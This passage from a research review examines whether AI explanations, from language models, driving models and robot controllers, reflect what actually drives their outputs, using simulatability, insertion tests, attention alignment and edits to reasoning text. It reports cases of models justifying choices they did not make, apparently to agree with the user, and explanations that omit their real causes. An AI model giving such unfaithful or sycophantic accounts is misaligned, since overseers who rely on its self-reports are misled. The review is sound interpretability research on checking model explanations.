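An experiment by Hase and colleagues helps separate the two routes. They co-trained two versions of T5-Base with the same losses. In one, the explanation generator received the model's answer, and in the other it received only the question. They scored the explanations by simulatability, which is how well an observer, here another T5 model, can predict the model's answer. An explanation scores +1 if it turns the observer's wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference.

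An explanation that merely restates the answer would do well on this score. Hase and colleagues therefore divide the explanations into those from which the observer can guess the answer without seeing the question ("leaking") and the rest. They average the scores within each group, then take the mean of the two averages:

LAS = ½ (mean score of leaking explanations + mean score of non-leaking explanations).

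Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and average +0.10, while the other 10 average −0.30. The plain average is +0.06, but the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is −0.10, or −10 points.

On e-SNLI, the co-trained model scored 4.3 when it generated explanations with access to the answer, the same as human explanations, and −15.8 without it. On CoS-E the scores were −1.3 and −7.1, a difference within the margin of error. Without access to the answer, the co-trained model's explanations misled the observer more often than they helped, mostly because of explanations that did not reveal the answer. Most of the match between explanations and answers on e-SNLI therefore seems to come from access to the answer, and little from the shared weights.

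A good LAS indicates only that the explanation and answer agree, since an explanation based on the printed answer can help an observer predict that answer regardless of how the model produced it. The automatic observer also only roughly approximates a human one. When three of the researchers acted as observers on 600 examples, their scores for individual explanations had a correlation of only 0.29 with the automatic observer's.

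A more direct test is to give the model a false account of what it answered. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked fifteen language models to choose the better of two chatbot replies, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other one and asked it to elaborate. When the models could still see their original reasoning, nine of them accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of trials. When they could see only their choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, so it justified a choice it had not made in about half the trials. Six models almost always objected, whether or not they could see their reasoning. The true choice remained in the conversation, so some models may have deferred to the user instead of losing track of their choice. Still, when a model accepted the false account, its explanation followed the choice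 it was told it had made, not the computation behind its original choice.

### Explaining before answering

A model that writes its explanation first cannot be justifying an answer it has already printed. Camburu and colleagues compared the two orders in 2018, using recurrent networks. Their answer-first model was right 83.96% of the time, almost the same as a model that gave no explanations. Among the first 100 test questions, it gave a correct explanation for 34.68% of those it answered correctly. In the explain-first version, one network wrote an explanation and another chose the answer from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.71%, but 64.27% of the explanations were correct.

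The order of outputs accounts for only part of that improvement. The better explain-first model had an attention mechanism that the answer-first model lacked, and the explain-first model without it had a 49.8% share of correct explanations. The researchers also selected the answer-first model for its accuracy on answers and the explain-first models for their explanations. They conclude that a correct answer from an explain-first model gives more confidence that the model was right for the right reasons.

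Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated the comparison with T5. Their pipeline was a strict chain of two separately trained networks. The first turned the question into an explanation, and the second chose an answer from the explanation, without the question but with the answer options for CoS-E. The pipeline had twice as many parameters as the joint model.

| Accuracy (%) | e-SNLI | CoS-E, 3 options | CoS-E, 5 options |
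|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the question, no explanation | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Joint model, answer then explanation | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |
| Pipeline, explanation then answer | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Answer from a human explanation alone | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Answer from a human explanation and the question | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |

The pipeline's accuracy was more than ten points lower than the joint model's on both versions of CoS-E. One cause was poor explanations. The network that wrote them was trained without answers, so it had to infer what to justify without having been trained to do so. When the researchers gave the answering network the joint model's explanations instead, its accuracy on the three-option questions rose from 53.47% to 62.00%.

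The other cause of the lost accuracy would remain even with perfect explanations. Adding the question back to human explanations raised accuracy by 1.05, 5.58 and 12.21 points, so the explanations did not contain everything needed to answer. A typical one, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", makes sense as a reason only if you know the question. The gain was smallest on e-SNLI, whose annotators were told to write self-contained explanations. Recovering the lost accuracy requires showing the question to the answering network, which can then answer without using the explanation.

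Even in a strict chain, the answer can depend on the text without depending on the stated reason. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) notes that a list of templates covers 97.4% of the explanations in e-SNLI's training data. For example, "X is the same as Y" signals that the first sentence in a pair implies the second. The explaining network could compute an answer by any method and convey it through the choice of template. The answering network could then recover the answer from the phrasing without using X and Y.

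### Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

Atanasova and colleagues tested explanations by inserting words into the question until the model's answer changed, then checking whether the new explanation mentioned any of those words. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the model judges that it neither implies nor contradicts "A tall person in a suit". Inserting "blue" before "suit" in that statement changes the answer to "contradiction", but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the suit's color.

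They applied the test to the same four T5 designs that Hase and colleagues used, two with a joint model and two with separate networks for the explanation and the answer. The table gives the percentage of answer-changing insertions that were missing from the explanation.

| Design | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, explanation from the question only | 53.3 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Joint, explanation from the question and answer | 48.6 | 85.6 | 73.8 |
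| Separate, one explanation from the question | 58.3 | 87.5 | 77.4 |
| Separate, one explanation for each possible answer | 55.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 |

The joint models have slightly lower omission rates than the separate ones on e-SNLI, but no consistent advantage on CoS-E or on ComVE, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence defies common sense. If joint training tied explanations to answers, the joint models should have clearly lower rates. A further test turned each explanation into a new input and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. On ComVE, the joint models failed this test more often (37 to 40% of cases) than the separate ones (23 to 29%). Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the four designs.

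Omission rates have a loophole, because a model that copies the whole question into its explanation never omits anything. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore use a correlation, the phi-CCT. For each inserted word, let *I* be 1 if it changed the answer and *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions it, with 0 otherwise. Then

phi-CCT = corr(*I*, *M*).

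Suppose 20 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention 15 of those 20 and 20 of the other 80. The phi-CCT is then about 0.42. A model that mentions inserted words equally often whether or not they change the answer has an expected score of zero.

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters, with the explanation placed before the answer and after it. Explanations were more faithful in more accurate models and, within each model family, in larger ones. But even a large model's explanation can omit a word that changed its answer. Given a text about a man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, Qwen2.5-72B gave a 99.8% probability that the text neither implies nor contradicts "An older man is outdoors". When the text described the building as "greyish", the model switched to "implies" with 93.8% probability, but its explanation mentioned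 only the sweeping.

Larger models' higher scores may not mean that they report their own reasoning better. Siegel and colleagues note that their tasks are ordinary common-sense questions, for which the most accurate method may also be the one people find most plausible. The explanations could then be faithful by coincidence, as with the annotators' sentences about driving. Consistent with this, models that imitated human explanations scored about as well as models that explained in their own way. If the match is a coincidence, the explanations would stop being faithful when a model's real reasons were ones that people would reject.

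The test can also miss reasons that the model uses. If a question already contains one sufficient reason, adding another won't change the answer, even if the model uses both. The test also counts a word as mentioned when the explanation calls it irrelevant. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) works with whole concepts instead of single words, and compares each concept's measured effect on the answer with how often the explanations imply that the concept affected it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues more broadly that most such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether the explanation describes the process behind the answer.

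### Current models

Explanations from recent models carry information about their behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), seeing a model's explanations made predictor models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting its behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. This accuracy rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones, which suggests that size stops helping beyond a modest level of capability. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained an answer by editing the input so that their own answer would change, and larger models succeeded much more often.

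Yeo and colleagues looked for a link between explanations and answers in the model's internal states. They changed key words in a question, restored the original internal states one at a time, and recorded how far each restoration brought back the original answer. They then did the same for the explanation and scored how similar the two patterns were, with 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. Scores ranged from −0.06 for a Gemma-2 model with 2 billion parameters to 0.51 for a chat version with 27 billion. This is more informative than noise, but the patterns could still be similar because both outputs need the same words from the question. The explanations also came after the answer, so here too the printed answer could have influenced them.

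*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking a model to explain its decision may influence that decision, and cites experiments in which such requests lowered accuracy. An explanation may then describe a decision the model would not have made without the request.

Several groups now train models on facts about the models' own behaviour instead of on human explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used explanations built from the input words that an attribution method had identified as important to the model. Faithfulness improved on all three tasks, and there were signs that the improvement transferred to unseen tasks. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes training models to predict whether an edit to a network's internal states would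 change its output. Before training, the models mostly guessed at random. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of edits to itself better than other models did, so it may have some access to its own workings that other models lack.

A model that can tell what influenced its answer may not mention that influence when it explains the answer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to judge, yes or no, whether an inserted phrase had changed their answer. The correlation between these judgements and the truth rose from near zero to more than 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention the phrases when asked to explain their answers. Only a reward for mentioning a phrase exactly when it had changed the answer fixed this, raising the phi-CCT from near zero to as much as 0.664. The skill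 carried over to new question sets but much less to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama improved somewhat on phrases that state the user's opinion, and Qwen did not improve.

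## What if the explanation is generated from the states that drive the action?

A text generator with its own access to the camera can describe a scene without using anything the controller computed. In 2018, Kim and colleagues tried to prevent this by tying the generator's attention to the controller's. Later driving models used the group's dataset, BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), but most did not tie the generator's attention to the controller's.

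### Attending to the same parts of the image

The controller receives the four latest camera frames and measurements of the car's motion. It divides the view into a 12 by 20 grid and represents each region with 64 numbers. It then gives each region an attention weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes the acceleration and change of course from the weighted sum, so a region with a weight near zero has almost no influence.

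Kim and colleagues trained the controller first, froze its weights, and then trained the text generator, so learning to explain could not change how the model drives, as it can in co-training. They compared three generators. With strong alignment, the generator has no attention map of its own and receives the controller's weighted sums, one for each frame. With weak alignment, it learns its own map but is penalized when that map differs from the controller's. The third learns its own map without a penalty.

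The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two maps. If *c*ₜᵢ is the controller's weight for region *i* at time *t*, and *g*ₜᵢ is the generator's, then

penalty = *λ* Σₜ Σᵢ *c*ₜᵢ (log *c*ₜᵢ − log *g*ₜᵢ),

where *λ* sets its strength. Suppose an image has only two regions, and the controller gives the crossing a weight of 0.9 and the pavement 0.1. If the generator's weights are 0.5 and 0.5, the sum for that frame is 0.37. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, it is 1.76. The sum is zero only if the maps are identical.

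The researchers scored the explanations with CIDEr-D, which counts the phrases a generated sentence shares with an annotator's and gives more credit for rare ones. They also had three judges review each explanation for 250 video intervals, and counted an explanation as correct if at least two judges accepted it.

| Generator | CIDEr-D, best setting | CIDEr-D, same controller settings | Explanations that judges accepted |
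|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 61.99 | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 66.09 | 62.24 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 69.52 | 64.19 | 66.0% |

The first column makes alignment look more effective than it was. The best aligned generators worked with a controller trained with an extra penalty for spreading its attention widely, but Kim and colleagues ran the unaligned generator only with a controller trained without the penalty. Without the penalty, strong alignment adds 0.25 points and weak alignment adds 2.20. The unaligned generator might also have improved with the more focused controller, whose internal states and predictions were different. The penalty made the controller's driving slightly less accurate, raising the average error in acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

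The judges' verdicts are also inconclusive. The percentages correspond to 160, 156 and 165 accepted explanations, and each has a sampling error of about three percentage points because the judges saw a sample of 250 intervals.

Both measures score how well an explanation matches what observers would write or accept, so neither tests whether the explanation depends on the controller. All three generators also receive the predicted controls, so even the unaligned one is an act-first design and can infer a likely reason from the action.

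Kim and colleagues' check on their annotators suggests how well such guesses could score. In 165 clips, two annotators had described the action in identical words, and their explanations had a CIDEr score of 200.72 against each other. An explanation taken from a different video with the same action description still scored 136.72. Someone who knew only the action could therefore have reached about two thirds of the annotators' score.

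Strong alignment does guarantee one kind of dependence, because any change in the controller's attention changes the generator's input. In one clip, the controller attended to the vehicle ahead. The aligned generators' explanations included a slow car in front, while the unaligned generator's explanation was that the car was turning right. But an attention map only shows which regions the controller gets information from, not which information it uses. The 64 numbers for a crossing may represent both the painted stripes and the pedestrian. The controller could brake because of the stripes while the generator, attending to the same region, produces an explanation about the pedestrian.

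A high attention weight does not prove that a region influenced the controller's output either. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a filter removed attended regions that did not affect the output, eliminating about 60% of the strongly attended pixels. They left this filter for future work. They also suggest that strong alignment may have done poorly with the judges because the controller can attend to a place where a stop sign could be but isn't. Attending to that place may be part of the controller's computation, but a sentence about it would match few annotators' explanations, so a more faithful generator could get a lower score.

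A better test would keep the video fixed and replace the controller with one that brakes for different reasons. If the explanations depend on the controller, they should change even when the predicted action stays the same.

### Higher scores without the link

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ADAPT*, trained a model on BDD-X in which two heads share a video encoder. One head generates a description of the manoeuvre and a reason for it, and the other predicts the car's control signals, such as speed and course. The training loss is the sum of the two heads' losses. Neither head receives the other's output, nothing aligns their attention, and each can run without the other.

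ADAPT, which lacks these links, produced explanations that scored much higher. Its reasons reached a CIDEr score of 102.6, compared with 69.5 for weak alignment, and judges accepted 90.3% of them, compared with 66.0%. Much of the improvement probably comes from ADAPT's newer video encoder, which was pretrained on a large collection of videos. These scores are a poor measure of how much an explanation depends on the predicted controls, since ADAPT scored higher even though its text generator had no access to those controls.

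Jin and colleagues found that training the control head improved the text. The score for reasons was 89.7 without that head, and 97.2 when the control signals were an extra input to the text generator instead of a second training task. They conclude that cues from one task help to shape the representation both tasks share. The control head influences the text only during training, so removing it afterwards would leave every sentence unchanged.

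The control head estimates the control signals for video frames that the encoder has already processed, in which a human was driving. ADAPT's sentences therefore explain a manoeuvre visible in the video, and would do so even if the network predicted the controls wrongly.

An earlier model shared even more of its network between the two tasks. In *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) replaced free text with a fixed list of 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green" or "solid line on the left". Their network picks out ten objects that seem relevant to driving, combines them with features of the whole scene, and predicts both the reasons and four possible actions from the resulting vector. The training data, BDD-OIA, contains 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets. Annotators marked every possible action, not just the one the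 driver took.

The researchers varied *λ*, the weight of the explanation loss, and measured accuracy by F1, which is 1 when a network finds all the correct labels and adds no wrong ones. The network's score for actions rose from 0.675 with *λ* at zero to 0.734 with *λ* at one. The largest gain, from 0.419 to 0.630, was for left turns and lane changes, which had few training examples. Xu and colleagues argue that the reasons expose the network to causal links, such as the one between a red light and stopping, so it doesn't have to learn them unaided.

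This gain, too, comes from training and doesn't show that the network used the reasons it named. In another of their experiments, adding the selected objects to the scene features raised the action score from 0.704 to 0.734 but the explanation score only from 0.419 to 0.422, although many of the reasons name objects. The two outputs may therefore have relied on different parts of the same vector, but the evidence is weak because the researchers compared separately trained networks rather than intervening in a single one.

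Later papers continue both lines of work. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses BDD-OIA and scores decisions by F1, and *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) was directly motivated by ADAPT.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Robot models that write out their reasoning before each action are slow. ThinkAct, one such VLA, generates about 250 tokens of reasoning and needs 7.5 seconds for each decision. Several groups have therefore replaced the text with a few latent vectors, lists of numbers that the model computes as intermediate steps. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the general form:

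*Z* = *R*(image, robot state, instruction),

action = *A*(image, robot state, instruction, *Z*).

The latent reasoning *Z* is an input to the action model *A*, so a decoder that turns *Z* into words would have access to states that can drive the robot. But *A* also has other inputs, so it may make little use of *Z*. Even if *A* relies heavily on *Z*, the decoder may describe a different part of *Z* from the one *A* uses.

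Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, built such a decoder. Training starts with a teacher model that writes its reasoning in full and learns by reinforcement from rewards for good plans. For each training example, the teacher writes five versions, and the researchers keep the one with the highest reward, *τ*⁺, and the one with the lowest, *τ*⁻. A student model computes six latent vectors *z* instead of writing text. A small language model, the verbalizer, then generates text from *z*. Their loss is

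*L* = −log *σ*(*β*[log(*p*(*τ*⁺ | *z*) / *p*(*τ*⁺)) − log(*p*(*τ*⁻ | *z*) / *p*(*τ*⁻))]),

where *p*(*τ*) is the probability of a text when the verbalizer has no latents, *σ* is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and *β* is 0.1. The loss falls when the latents make the better text more probable relative to the worse one. The verbalizer first learns to reproduce the better texts. The researchers then freeze it, so any further improvement has to come from the latents.

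The student then processes five extra tokens and converts them into points on the gripper's planned route. The action model attends to the states of these tokens, so the action comes from states computed after *z*, while the words come from *z* itself.

The design makes the explanation depend on the latents. The verbalizer doesn't receive the image, so any specific details it gets right about the scene must come from *z*. It is less certain that the action depends on *z*, because the route tokens can also draw on the image and the instruction. The verbalizer's targets come from the teacher, which is a separate model by the end of training, so the verbalizer learns what another source would write about the situation, as a generator trained on annotators' sentences does.

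Huang and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of the training. Without the verbalizer loss, average success on three sets of robot tasks fell from 68.2% to 66.9%, and the average score on questions about scenes and plans fell from 52.8 to 48.5. Making the latents easy to put into words improved the answers more than the actions. But the experiment compares models that learned different latents, so it doesn't show whether the content of the words affects the action within one model. Their published examples of decoded reasoning concern questions, such as whether a robot in a video has picked up a glass, and not the model's own movements.

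The paper acknowledges that the verbalizer occasionally produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions, but notes that these don't affect the robot because its action model never receives the text. This also means that success rates can't reveal a bad explanation, since a robot could complete every task while the verbalizer gave the wrong reason each time.

A direct test would be to change *z* until the decoded text names a different cup, then check whether the planned route and the arm also shift to that cup. The reverse test would be to look for changes in *z* that alter the arm's movement but not the text, which would reveal reasons the verbalizer omits. Huang and colleagues don't report either test.

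Two other recent models reason in latent vectors without decoding them into words. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (Bai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) begins with written reasoning about subtasks, movements and the target object, then replaces more and more of it with latent vectors. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) never uses written reasoning and states that the model's "thoughts" are not decoded into text.

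| Model | Decodes its latents into words | Inputs to the action model | Evidence about the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-ThinkAct | Yes, when someone wants to inspect them | States of the route tokens, robot state | Removing training losses, sample texts |
| Latent Reasoning VLA | No | Reasoning latents, image, instruction, predicted next image | Training variants, clustering, blurred and noisy images |
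| Continuous Reasoning | No | Decoded latent codes, image, instruction | Use by a second copy, ablations, plots of the latents during tasks |

Latents that start from written reasoning may not keep its meaning. Bai and colleagues gradually phase out the text loss, so that eventually only errors in the predicted images and actions shape the latents. They find that latents for different kinds of reasoning still form separate clusters, so the latents have not all become the same. However, a cluster for "movement" could form even if the action model ignored it.

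Success rates provide some evidence that the latents help. On four simulated tasks with 24 trials each, the model succeeded in 53 of 96 trials (55.2%) without any reasoning, 56 (58.3%) with written reasoning and 66 (68.8%) with latent reasoning about both text and future images. The advantage of written reasoning over none is too small to interpret. The larger gain from latents could come from better training or from extra computation at run time, and neither requires the latents to keep the meaning of the original sentences.

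Wu and colleagues set the stricter condition that a second model must be able to use the latent codes. In training, a copy whose weights are a running average of the model's own receives the codes and has to predict the correct action from them. Removing either this check or the codes lowered success when objects were in new positions or the task had changed. But the copy also receives the image and the instruction, so it could predict many actions without the codes. It is also nearly the same model, so its ability to use the codes does not mean that a person or an unrelated decoder could.

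They also plotted the latents while a robot sorted clothes. When someone threw the target socks from left to right, the latents moved from the pattern for socks on the left towards the pattern for socks on the right. In another trial, people threw in irrelevant objects, and the latents didn't shift until the target socks appeared. Both trials changed the image, which can change every internal state and the action together. To show that the latents drive the arm, the researchers would have to insert the pattern for socks on the right while the socks were still on the left.

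### Training a second model to read the states

An explainer can also be trained later, for a model that already exists. The existing model stays frozen, as in Kim and colleagues' study, while a language model learns to answer questions about the frozen model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal states. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced one such method, LatentQA, in 2024. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended the training to more kinds of task, including classification and predicting the text around an activation.

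One of their tests uses a model trained to play a game in which it must get the user to guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle receives the model's activations and names both the word and the goal. The experimenters can check the answer because they chose the secret, but no one knows in advance the correct explanation for an ordinary decision by a car or an agent.

The training targets share the weakness of observers' labels. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the LatentQA questions concern details of a prompt the model received, not the model's own reasoning. An oracle can often answer them by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and then reasoning about it as an outside reader would, which Bauer and colleagues call text inversion. This resembles the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues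 described, because the answer depends on the activations but doesn't describe what the model did with the prompt.

To fix this, they take the targets from what the model does next. A separate language model splits a written chain of reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing only the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's score on the researchers' own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where chance is zero. All their changes together raised it to 0.435.

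These oracles often hallucinate, although sampling several answers helps. On a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of cases. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be particularly valuable for models that reason in latent vectors, because these models produce no written reasoning to read. In other settings, they note, reading the written reasoning often gives the same insight.

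Natural language autoencoders need no written answers as training targets. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both models receive a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. A description that sounds sensible but omits what the activation contains would therefore score badly. But the reward also favors describing information in the activation that has no effect on the output. And because the two models learn together, they could in principle come to use words in ways that help reconstruction but mislead people.

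Only targets from interventions directly address what caused an output. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* replaced some of a model's internal states for a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of". It recorded whether the next word changed, and to what, and trained an explainer to predict the result. For a second set of targets, it removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from multiple-choice questions and recorded the new answer. Both kinds of target would change if the model changed, as would the labels made by erasing a pedestrian and recomputing the action.

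The researchers can check the explainer with the same procedure, by running new interventions and comparing its predictions with the results. The table gives the percentage of predictions about Qwen3-8B that were right about both whether the model's output would change and what the new output would be.

| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Replacing internal states | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
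| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Training accounts for most of the improvement. Llama also learned to predict more than half the results, so a model other than Qwen can infer many of them from the question and the inserted states. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions for which this happened about half the time.

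A larger explainer is not always better. When the task was to describe which inputs produce a given activation in Llama-3.1-8B, a trained copy of that model scored 49.7, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 33.8, even with extra training to match its internal states to the smaller model's. The researchers suggest that an explainer works best when its own states resemble the ones it describes.

Predicting the effect of one edit is a narrower task than explaining a decision. A researcher has already chosen which hint or group of internal states to ask about, so the explainer doesn't have to find the cause among thousands of candidates. The explainer also describes the original, frozen model rather than itself after training. The researchers recommend checking such explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

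## When a car or robot explains first, does its action follow the words?

A model that writes its explanation before it acts can use the explanation as an input, so nobody has to reconstruct its reasons from its internal states afterwards. But its action decoder can usually also use the observation without going through the explanation, and the observation may already contain everything the decoder needs. Whether the explanation affects the action then depends on how it reaches the decoder and on what the decoder learned to use during training.

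### Routes from the words to the action

The driving model AutoVLA uses a single sequence. Tokens for the images, the car's recent motion and the route instruction come first, then the reasoning text, then action tokens, each of which stands for a short movement. The action tokens can attend to the reasoning text, but also to everything before it.

Embodied chain-of-thought, which Zawalski, Chen and colleagues introduced for robots in 2024, has the same layout. At every control step, the model restates the task, writes a plan, picks the current subtask, names a movement and lists the objects it detects (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, *Fast ECoT*, 2025). It then generates the action, which takes about seven tokens.

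NVIDIA's Alpamayo models use an action expert. The language model first writes one sentence, such as an instruction to nudge left because of a stopped truck. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the expert then starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, enough for about six seconds of driving. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that each layer of the expert attends to all the cached states of the matching language-model layer, which cover the images, past motion, prompt and reasoning. Even the states of the words can carry visual information that the sentence omits, because the language model computed them while attending to the images.

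ORION, another driving model, answers questions about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. Its planner receives the state of a single planning token instead of the text, so the words can affect the path only by changing that state.

| Model | How the words reach the action | Bypass path |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | As earlier tokens in the same sequence | Image, motion and instruction tokens in that sequence |
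| Embodied chain-of-thought | As earlier tokens in the same sequence | Image and instruction tokens in that sequence |
| Alpamayo | Through cached states that the action expert attends to | Cached states of the images and past motion |
| ORION | Through the state of a planning token | Camera features that also shape the planning token |
| OmniDrive | They do not | The planning head's only source of information |

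### Driving well without the words

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a driving model performs without its reasoning, its cameras or its data about the car. They built about 50,000 training examples from recordings of human driving. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each example after seeing the path the driver later took. The researchers then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on different parts of the data.

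The table gives their results for three-second plans. The open-loop score, out of 100, compares a plan with the recorded human path. For the closed-loop score, a simulator carries out the plans while the other traffic moves as it did in the recording. "Car data" means text describing the car's current state, such as its speed, recent positions and navigation goal.

| What the model was trained with | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE from the human path (m) |
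|---|---|---|---|
| Images, car data and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 |
| Images and car data | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 |
| Car data only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 |
| Images and reasoning, without past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 |
| Images and reasoning, without past positions or current state | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 |
| Images and reasoning, without any car data | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 |

The model with no view of the road performed as well as the others. Over three seconds, a car mostly continues its current motion, so its speed and recent positions nearly determine its path. The action head in the two-unit network used the same shortcut.

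The steep fall in the last rows is less informative than it looks, because the images appear to show a single moment, which isn't enough to tell a car's speed. Even a model that reasoned perfectly about the scene would misjudge how far the car travels in three seconds.

Equal scores in the first two rows also don't prove that the first model ignores its text, because the rows compare separately trained models, and a model could depend on its reasoning without driving any better. Song and colleagues therefore intervened on the first model. They replaced the decision at the end of its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue to the path. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. If following the wrong decision lowers the score in a scene by about 40 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst models in the table, a fall of 0.17 would mean the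 model followed it in fewer than one scene in 200.

That estimate is rough because the score measures the quality of a plan, not how far the edit moved it. A path could shift by half a metre and score the same. The edit also left the rest of the reasoning in place, including the analysis behind the original decision, so the model had text supporting both the original decision and the edited one. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene had just as little effect on the score, which was 92.36.

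### What attention weights can show

Song and colleagues also added up the attention weights from the path tokens to each part of the input, using a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning. In the final layer, 27.0% of the attention went to the car data, 19.4% to the reasoning, 1.8% to the images and the rest to other text. While the model was writing its reasoning, the images' share rose from 2.9% in the shallow layers to 11.5% in the final one. They conclude that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected.

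The weights alone cannot support that conclusion. A share of 19.4% is not small, and if weights measured influence, the contradictory decision should have made the path worse than it did. Like Kim and colleagues' attention maps, the weights show where the network gets information but not which information it uses, so swapping "left" for "right" could change nothing even when the weight is large. The low share for images can understate their influence, because the reasoning tokens have already taken in visual information and the path can receive it from them without attending to the images.

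Two further interventions by Song and colleagues give better evidence. In one, they added a false sideways velocity, equal to 10% of the car's speed, to the car data. This moved the end of the planned path by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the false velocity would have carried the car. In the other, they mirrored the car's recent positions, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre also changed sides, but in every case they inspected, the text still correctly justified the original direction.

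### Editing the words in four driving models

In that study, the people testing the models had also trained them, using data built for the test. Manalu and colleagues instead took four published driving models and edited the text each one had generated. They used 799 scenes from one dataset and 349 driving events from another, with three random seeds.

Two of their five edits remove the content. One deletes the text, and the other replaces it with the same number of filler tokens, such as dots and line breaks. The other three change the decision by having a language model rewrite it to say something different, negating it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene. The researchers subtract the displacement caused by a paraphrase from the displacement caused by each edit, then compare the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras. To check the procedure,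 they also run each model's unedited text through it.

The table expresses their average displacements as percentages of the camera effect.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Camera effect (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 2.58 |
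| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 3.28 |

Deleting the text affects the actions of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. In ORION, a rewritten decision moves the path slightly less than a paraphrase does. In Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning has the larger effect. All three decision edits move its path, but deleting the sentence has no more effect than paraphrasing it.

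When Alpamayo-1.5's sentence is deleted, the action expert computes much the same path from the images and the car's motion, but when the sentence gives a false decision, it computes a different one. So the action doesn't need the words, though they can alter it. Both results make sense if the sentence usually agrees with what the action expert would have done anyway.

Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture as Alpamayo-1.5 but lacks its reinforcement learning, and only one of the three decision edits moved its path much. So architecture alone doesn't determine how much a model's words affect its actions.

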